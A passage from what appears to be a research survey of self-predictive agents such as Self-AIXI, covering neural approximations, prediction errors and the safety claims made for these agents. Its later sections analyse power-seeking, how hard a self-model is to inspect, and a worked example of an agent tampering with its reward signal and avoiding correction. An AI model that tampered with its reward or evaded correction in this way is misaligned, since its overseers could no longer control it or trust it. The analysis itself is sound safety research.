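Self-AIXI also requires the model to keep learning from the agent's improved choices. The closest neural version is the agent from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, whose training method is called Predictive Policy Improvement. After estimating Q-values by simulating the game inside its own network p, the agent chooses actions with probability

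π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp( β · Q(h, a) )

where β sets how strongly the values change the network's predictions. Suppose the network gives cooperation a probability of 0.2, cooperation is worth 1 more than defection, and β = 2. The agent then cooperates with probability 0.65. If the network learned this new behaviour perfectly and the values stayed the same, the next round of improvement would raise the probability to 0.93. Unlike Self-AIXI's maximum, this rule never rules out an action that the network considers possible.

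The agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when half of their training games were against another learning agent and half against randomly generated players. Without the random players, or when the agents knew from the start whom they were facing, they ended up defecting. The proposed explanation is that agents learn to adapt during a game by playing varied opponents, that this lets others pressure them into cooperating, and that two agents that pressure each other both become more cooperative.

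A2C, an ordinary model-free algorithm, also learned to cooperate under the same conditions, so the cooperation does not depend on self-prediction or on an agent treating its own action as evidence about the other player.

Other recent systems combine only some of these parts. *Enhancing Policy Learning with World-Action Model* (Han and Yilmaz, 2026) trains a world model to predict actions as well as observations, then uses it as a simulator to improve a separate policy. *PRISM* (2026) is closer to MC-Self-AIXI. It adds an action predictor to a fixed world model and uses the predicted actions to guide planning. But the predictor learns which actions lead towards a goal, whereas MC-Self-AIXI's self-model learns which actions the agent tends to choose.

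### Errors from choosing the highest prediction

Replacing an exact mixture with a learned predictor adds errors. An agent that chooses the action with the highest predicted value then tends to choose actions whose value the predictor overestimates.

Suppose a chess position has 30 legal moves. One wins 55% of the time and the others 50%. The predictor is exactly right about the best move, but its errors on the other 29 are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The probability that at least one of the 29 is rated above the best move is 1 − 0.841²⁹, or about 99%. The highest of the 29 predictions averages about 60%, so the program nearly always plays a worse move and overestimates its chance of winning. With only one alternative, it would make this mistake 16% of the time. In a real network, errors are partly shared between the moves of one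 position, which weakens the effect because a shared error does not change how the moves rank.

When an exact Bayesian mixture chooses the action with the highest Q-value, that estimate is not too high on average over the mixture's own prior, because each Q-value is already the expected value given the history. A network's probabilities do not account for its own approximation error, so nothing corrects for that error.

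AIQI can correct an overestimate by taking the action and observing the return, as long as its predictor keeps learning, but a network trained once on a fixed dataset cannot correct itself this way. Ruoss and colleagues report that their program occasionally makes tactical mistakes. These may partly come from overestimated moves, though they did not test this explanation.

A network is likely to make its largest errors on actions that were rare in training, for the same reason that it can be badly wrong about rare environments. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes the action it estimates to be worse in only one step out of 2,000. If a network's predictions of returns have an average excess log-loss of 0.001 bits, the excess on that action can be as high as 2 bits. But the agent needs an accurate estimate of that action's value to determine whether to change its behaviour. If the estimate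 is too high, the agent tries the action and gets new data, but if it is too low, the agent can avoid the action for a long time.

Ruoss and colleagues avoided much of this problem by labelling every legal move, including bad ones. In tests with their small model, a network trained only to predict Stockfish's best move solved 65.7% of puzzles, while one trained on the same number of positions to predict each position's value solved 77.5%. They suggest that much of this difference may come from training the first network only on expert moves.

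*ObsSpec* (2026) shows how a predictor becomes outdated as the agent's policy changes. It trains a language-model agent that uses software tools, while a smaller model predicts the tools' outputs to reduce waiting time. A predictor frozen after step 100 of the agent's training was 4.8 percentage points less accurate at step 200 than one that kept training, and 9.1 points less accurate at step 500. The updated predictor had also trained for longer, which may account for part of the gap.

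### Actions mistaken for evidence

A sequence model can also draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Without this information, the model picks a box at random. But because the chosen box always contained the prize in its training data, it then predicts the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

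A longer example shows how this can lead to persistently bad choices. A slot machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows the best arm, θ, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model trained on the expert's behaviour now plays without knowing θ. If it treats its own action a as evidence, it updates its beliefs after each outcome o by

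w(θ | a, o) ∝ w(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose it pulls arm 3 first and gets nothing. The prior probability that arm 3 is the best was 0.2. The failure should lower this to 0.08, but the model raises it to 0.33. Choosing arm 3 multiplies its odds against any other arm by six, because an expert would probably have chosen the best arm, while the failure only divides them by three. If every later pull of arm 3 also failed, the model's probability that it is the best would keep rising.

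The remedy is to treat the action as an intervention, which means leaving out the factor for the action:

w(θ | do(a), o) ∝ w(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The model then learns from the outcomes of its actions but not from having chosen them. Sampling actions with these corrected weights is equivalent to Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls with each method. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, pulling the same bad arm 19 times in one of them. When it treated its actions as interventions, it mostly pulled the best arm by the end of all three runs.

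Self-AIXI already has this remedy, because its actions update only the self-model. Combining the self-model and the world model in one network can lose this separation. Whether that causes a problem depends on whose actions the network learned from. If all the training actions came from an agent that knew only the history, they would carry no extra information about θ, and the factor P(a | θ) would make no difference. An expert's actions do carry such information. The embedded agents from the earlier section deliberately treat their own actions as evidence, which is sound when their hypotheses correctly describe where those actions come from. For example, two copies of a program do tend to act alike. But a model that does not know the best arm is mistaken if it treats its own actions as those of an expert who does.

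Ortega and colleagues propose "counterfactual teaching" to train a network to treat its actions as interventions. The network predicts the expert's next action and then acts on that prediction. The expert, who knows θ, reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on how much probability the network gave to that action. The sequence continues from the network's action, so the network's context contains its own choices during training too.

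This requires an expert who can respond to the network's mistakes. Recorded demonstrations are not enough, because they do not show what the expert would have done after a different action, given the same hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues considered learning from such recordings alone an open problem. The difficulty disappears if nothing relevant is hidden, and shrinks if the observations soon reveal the hidden facts.

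### Which theorem assumptions fail

Each practical substitution breaks at least one assumption behind the convergence results.

| Substitution | Assumption that no longer holds |
|---|---|
| Context trees instead of universal mixtures | The class contains the agent's true policy or the true distribution of its returns. |
| Simulations instead of exact Q-values | The agent takes the action with the highest exact Q-value. |
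| Exploration that dies out in MC-Self-AIXI | Every action keeps at least a fixed positive probability. |
| Few return levels and N = H in AIQI-CTW | The parameters meet the requirements of Theorem 4.6. |
| A neural network instead of a mixture | The predictor gives every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. |
| Stockfish's values instead of the program's own returns | The predicted values describe the policy that will actually make the later choices. |
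| Expert data in a joint network | The hypotheses correctly describe where the agent's actions come from. |

A context tree of limited depth can represent only sources whose next bit depends on a limited number of recent bits. A policy produced by tree search over a changing model will usually not be such a source. Catt and colleagues expect Self-AIXI to still perform well if its policy class contains one close to the optimal policy, but they leave the analysis to future work.

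MC-Self-AIXI's exploration rate is 0.2 × 0.999^t at step t, so it takes only about 200 random actions in total, but the proof for ε-greedy Self-AIXI requires exploration that never stops.

AIQI-CTW uses 9 return levels in two of the tasks, which is too few for Theorem 4.6 to guarantee anything. The theorem requires at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) levels, so with 9 levels ε would have to exceed 1, and values never differ by more than 1. Rounding the returns may still have done little harm in practice. In the grid task, 13 levels are exactly enough to represent every possible undiscounted total of 12 rewards that are each 0 or 1.

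Catt and colleagues recommend Self-AIXI as a way to use large language models, but they acknowledge that it loses its guarantees if a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian one. Evidence that neural versions work therefore has to come from experiments.

### How close trained agents come to the Bayes-optimal ones

In small tasks, researchers can compute the Bayes-optimal agent and compare a network with it. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues did this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) for ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing between two slot-machine arms. They trained LSTMs on 20-step episodes, with new hidden parameters in each episode. In the slot-machine tasks, the networks had to learn when to explore from reward alone.

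The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and separate training runs converged to the same behaviour. The networks thus learned to choose approximately Bayes-optimal actions, including exploratory ones, without searching during play.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two kinds of agent. They trained a small network to translate one agent's states into the other's, then checked whether the translated states produced the same outputs. Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked well, but the reverse often did not, seemingly because the LSTMs store unnecessary details. For example, a Bayesian predictor of coin flips is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads because only the counts matter, but an LSTM may be in different states.

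Even a perfect match would reproduce only Bayes-optimal preferences. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that Bayes-optimal agents consider only the average return. They are indifferent between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and an even chance of 0 or 1, and they act in unfamiliar situations as if they knew the uncertainty exactly. The paper changes the training to make agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge.

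In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) found that a standard recurrent agent trained on reward alone came close to the optimal return on slot-machine tasks and easier versions of Tiger. It failed on the hardest version, in which the tiger moves and listening is unreliable.

The standard agent also failed on a task with eleven arms. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the exact amount reveals which arm pays 5. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm first but did not consistently use the information.

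Kuo and colleagues then added a part that learns to predict the next observation and reward. The agent chooses its actions based on a compact summary of the history, and only the prediction loss trains this summary. The new agent came close to the optimal return on both tasks, and its internal states matched the optimal agent's more closely than before.

The predictive agent also adapted better to a changed task. Kuo and colleagues trained both agents on a moving tiger with 70% reliable listening, then tested them with 80% reliability. The predictive agent had an average return of −15.9, close to optimal, while the standard agent had −25.6. All of these tasks are small enough that the optimal solution can be computed, so the results do not show how closely larger agents approach it.

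## Safety claims about self-predictive agents

Catt and colleagues suggest that Self-AIXI is safer than AIXI in one respect, because people can inspect its model of its own behaviour. Later work claims that a modified Self-AIXI seeks power for its own sake, and that self-prediction helps an agent take account of being part of the world. All three claims rest on theoretical arguments.

### Inspecting the self-model

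Catt and colleagues argue that people can analyse the self-model ζ on its own, and that an agent with separate beliefs about itself and its environment is easier to interpret and verify than one that mixes them. They did not test this claim, and they concede that replacing the Bayesian self-model with a black-box predictor removes both this advantage and the optimality guarantees.

The self-model of their small test agent is a context tree, which stores how often a 0 and a 1 followed each short sequence of recent bits. An inspector could go through the whole tree and list the contexts in which the agent is likely to open a door in the Tiger task without listening first.

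A mixture over all programs is much harder to inspect. Even if a few programs have most of the weight, no general method can determine what a program will do after every possible history. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) derives this limit from Rice's theorem, which rules out any program that decides whether arbitrary programs have a given non-trivial property. The paper also describes how designers can avoid this limit by building systems only from parts and operations that they have already proved to have the property.

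For Self-AIXI, this would mean admitting only verified policies to the class. If every policy gives a forbidden action a probability of at most 0.001, then so does ζ, because ζ is an average of the policies. But this bound verifies only the self-model. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and a low probability under ζ does not lower an action's Q-value. The agent could therefore take the forbidden action at every opportunity. Its true policy would then lie outside the verified class, so the grain-of-truth condition would fail too.

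The self-model is also least reliable in situations the agent has avoided, which may be the ones an inspector cares about most. In the trap example, ζ assigned a probability of 0.1 to a second "down", although the agent would have chosen it with certainty. Even with an accurate forecast of the agent's actions, an inspector can't tell from the forecast alone whether they are harmful, since that depends on the environment.

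A simple design does not guarantee a readable self-model either. The essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that a short program for intelligence would become unreadable as it learned, because fully compressed knowledge looks like noise. The essay presents this as intuitive speculation, but part of the argument rests on Shane Legg's theorem that a computable predictor that can learn every sequence up to some complexity must be about that complex itself. The theorem applies to both Bayesian predictors and neural networks.

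### When a network does the predicting

If a neural network replaces ζ, an inspector can still enter any history and read off the predicted probability of each action. The inspector loses the list of candidate policies with their weights, and the bound on how often the predictions can be wrong.

In one respect, a fixed network is easier to verify than an arbitrary program, because a computer can settle many questions about it given enough time. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies such questions by difficulty. Deciding whether any input leads to a specified kind of output is NP-complete, and several checks that a property holds for all inputs are co-NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no method can answer all such questions in polynomial time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that verification is undecidable for architectures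 that can run any program, but that some restricted systems and properties may be easy to check.

An inspector could also look inside the network. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes. Each symbol combined the outputs of all five, and nothing in the data revealed how many there were. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. After training on independent processes, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's internal activity. A linear readout recovered the network's probability estimates for each process's hidden state.

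Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent given the observed symbols. Self-AIXI's beliefs about its policy and its environment are independent in this way, because actions update only its beliefs about its policy and percepts update only its beliefs about its environment. A single network trained to imitate both mixtures might therefore represent each in a separate part, where an inspector could find the self-model.

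This is a conjecture, since Shai and colleagues did not study agents. They also knew in advance which hidden processes to look for. In a joint model of an agent and its copy, the agent's policy and its environment would not be independent. When Shai and colleagues made their processes dependent, the networks still learned separate representations first, which made them somewhat less accurate, and only gradually added the missing dimensions.

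### From a KL term to empowerment

*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over its future. It is the mutual information between the agent's next k actions and their outcome, maximized over ways of choosing the actions. An agent with two possible actions has 1 bit of empowerment if they lead to different rooms and 0 bits if they lead to the same room.

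Their version of Self-AIXI chooses actions by the rule

π_S(h) = argmax_a { Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − λ ln [ π*(a | h) / ζ(a | h) ] }

Here π* is the optimal policy and λ is the weight of the added term. The logarithm's average over actions drawn from π* is the KL divergence from π* to ζ. Catt and colleagues' agent does not have the added term, although Hayashi and Takahashi describe it as an established part of Self-AIXI. They also note that setting λ to zero recovers the original agent.

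Their argument has four steps, where z stands for the next k actions:

1. They write the mutual information I as the average of ln [ p(z | outcome) / p(z) ], which measures how much the outcome reveals about the actions.
2. Because p(z | outcome) is hard to compute, they replace it with an approximation q. The result, called variational empowerment, is the maximum over q of I minus the KL divergence from p(z | outcome) to q.
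3. They set p(z | outcome) equal to the product of π*'s action probabilities, and q equal to the product of ζ's. The KL divergence then becomes the sum of the divergences from π* to ζ over the k steps.
4. As ζ learns to match π*, the divergence falls to zero, so variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

The last step does not show that the agent gains control. Since KL divergence is never negative, variational empowerment is a lower bound on I, and a better q tightens the bound without changing I. Suppose the agent chooses at random between two actions that lead to different rooms, and q assigns the correct action a probability of 0.6 given the room. The estimate is log₂(0.6/0.5), or about 0.26 bits. As q improves, the estimate rises to 1 bit, which is how much control the agent had all along. To seek empowerment, the agent would have to prefer actions that lead to situations with a higher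 I, but the rule contains no such preference.

The third step also has a problem. In the definition of empowerment, q infers past actions from their outcome, whereas ζ predicts the next action from the history before it. For k = 1, replacing q with ζ makes p(z | outcome) the same as p(z), so the mutual information is zero however much control the agent has.

The term can lead the agent to choose a worse action, because a positive λ penalizes actions that π* favours more than ζ does. Suppose two actions have Q-values of 0.6 and 0.5, π* gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and ζ gives each a probability of 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the scores are about 0.54 and 0.66, so the agent takes the worse action. The paper's appendix gives λ as positive in one place and negative in another. A negative λ would favour the optimal policy's choices, but the agent would have to compute π* to use it, which Self-AIXI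 was designed to avoid.

Hayashi and Takahashi also rely on the 2023 convergence theorem to claim that the divergence goes to zero. But in the trap example, the divergence grows even for the original agent, because the optimal policy always opens with "down" while ζ assigns ever higher probability to "up". If the two policies in the class start with equal weights, the divergence at the opening move rises from 2 bits to about 11 over ten episodes. If the divergence does go to zero, the added term vanishes for the actions that π* takes, so it has no lasting effect on them.

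Developers more often use KL terms to restrain an agent by keeping it close to a trusted policy. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, found that this does not reliably control an advanced agent if the KL term uses a Bayesian model of the trusted policy instead of the policy itself. Self-AIXI's ζ models the agent's own behaviour, so staying close to it would not make the agent follow a trusted policy.

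### Power as a means to reward

An agent without the added term may still seek power because power helps it obtain reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) review arguments that AIXI would seek arbitrary power to intervene in how it receives its reward. These arguments do not involve empowerment.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines the more general idea that power is useful for most goals. To illustrate, suppose an agent's utilities for five outcomes are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution. One option lets it choose among three of the outcomes, and the other lets it choose between the remaining two. The best outcome is among the three 60% of the time, so 60% of such agents prefer the option with more choices. Tarsney finds some truth in the general idea but proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power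 without some information about its goals. The idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

The known goal of AIXI and Self-AIXI is reward, so they seek control only where they expect it to bring more reward. Hayashi and Takahashi's *Universal AI maximizes variational empowerment* suggests that a purely reward-driven agent might be indifferent between a region with many options and one with few if both give the same short-term reward. But a reward maximizer that looks further ahead would prefer the region with many options, though only if those options led to higher rewards later. A post about the paper, with the same title, presents power-seeking as unavoidable for reward maximizers, which the paper's derivation does not establish.

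How much Self-AIXI values control also depends on its self-model. Suppose one room has a single lever that always gives a reward of 0.5. Another has ten levers, and the agent knows that one of them gives a reward of 1, which one it is, and that the others give nothing. AIXI prefers the second room because it plans to pull the right lever. If Self-AIXI's self-model predicts that it will pull levers at random, it expects only 0.1 per pull there and prefers the first room. Once the self-model has learned to predict good choices, Self-AIXI values the extra options much as AIXI does.

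### What has been proved about AIXI as part of the world

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who affects it only by pressing buttons and does not expect the game to interfere with their thinking. Critics have long argued that such an agent would fail if it were part of its environment. Wyeth and Hutter tried to turn these criticisms into theorems.

Their results concern joint AIXI, which applies ordinary Solomonoff induction to actions and percepts together. In the simplest environment they consider, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI's usual mixture ξ learns this rule whatever the agent does. For the joint mixture, however, there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the correct reward infinitely often gets a probability below some fixed number less than 1. The probability of the whole series of rewards, given the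 actions, therefore falls to zero, whereas under ξ it never drops below a fixed positive number.

No program can produce this sequence of actions, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI ever would. They also prove that rescaling the mixture's predictions so that they add up to 1 removes the problem in deterministic environments, where the predictions then converge whatever actions are taken. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. The theorems show how prediction might fail in joint AIXI, but they do not show that ordinary AIXI would damage itself.

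### Predicting one's own faults

Wyeth discusses Nate Soares's thought experiment in which an agent can safely take one prize from a box or try to crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a long computation, and the box destroys the prizes if it detects too much heat from the agent. Soares argued that AIXI cannot handle this because it does not model itself as running on hardware. Wyeth replies that a practical version of AIXI could learn from experience which of its choices lead to heat. Overheating that changes the agent's decisions is harder to handle, because AIXI plans its decisions and does not predict them.

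The robot at the nuclear disaster site faces this harder case. Suppose it earns 0.6 per step outside a radioactive room. Inside, the right action earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0, but radiation makes the hardware execute the wrong action half the time. If the history records the actions the hardware executed, AIXI learns the correct rewards for both actions but still values the room at 1 per step, so it goes in. Self-AIXI can learn that its actions inside are right only half the time. It then values the room at about 0.5 per step and stays outside.

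AIXI can also learn about the faults if the history records the actions it intended, because the faults then look like randomness in the environment. Wyeth and Hutter designed a "hardened AIXI" that uses this principle and recalculates its intended actions at every step. Self-prediction is therefore only one solution to the problem.

### Damage and tampering

The self-model gives Self-AIXI beliefs about its future actions but not about the hardware that produces them. ζ's probabilities for the next action always add up to 1, so ζ cannot represent the agent never acting again. The environment model can represent an end to all percepts, but the same is true of AIXI's environment model. Self-AIXI also cannot learn from experience that destruction is permanent, because it would not survive to use the lesson, which is also why exploration is dangerous.

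Keeping the two models separate makes some damage harder for Self-AIXI to understand. If a knock affects both the robot's motors and its camera, Self-AIXI learns about the motor faults through ζ and the camera faults through ξ, and its prior does not link them to a common cause. Wyeth thinks the separation makes little sense as a theory of embedded agency, and notes that Catt and colleagues designed it to model how agents learn from their own improved choices. With a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI can still approximately learn that it is part of the world, because its mixtures can imitate a joint mixture.

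Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring represent damage more directly. In their most extreme model, the agent is only a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that runs the environment, so the environment can overwrite any part of it. Wyeth and Hutter think this model may capture every problem of embedded agency, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

Self-prediction does not address reward tampering either. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes between changing the program that computes the reward and influencing the feedback that trains it. In one example, an agent that should learn whether to collect rocks or diamonds gets more reward by altering its reward function and avoiding correction. Self-AIXI has the same incentive to tamper as AIXI because both maximize the reward signal they expect to receive.

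Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step, and tampering takes two steps without reward but then gives 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, the full plan is worth 0.81, so AIXI tampers if it predicts these rewards correctly. If Self-AIXI's self-model gives the second step a probability of only 0.1, and otherwise predicts a return to work, the first step is worth about 0.57 and the agent keeps working. But if it took the first step by accident, finishing would be worth 0.9 and returning to work 0.6, so it would finish. An inspector who read the self-model beforehand would have seen a probability of only 0.1 for that second step.

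*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes changing the agent's goal. The agent uses the reward signal as evidence about which utility function to maximize, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to tamper with the signal. The constraint depends on the agent's beliefs, so the designers do not have to list every action that counts as tampering.
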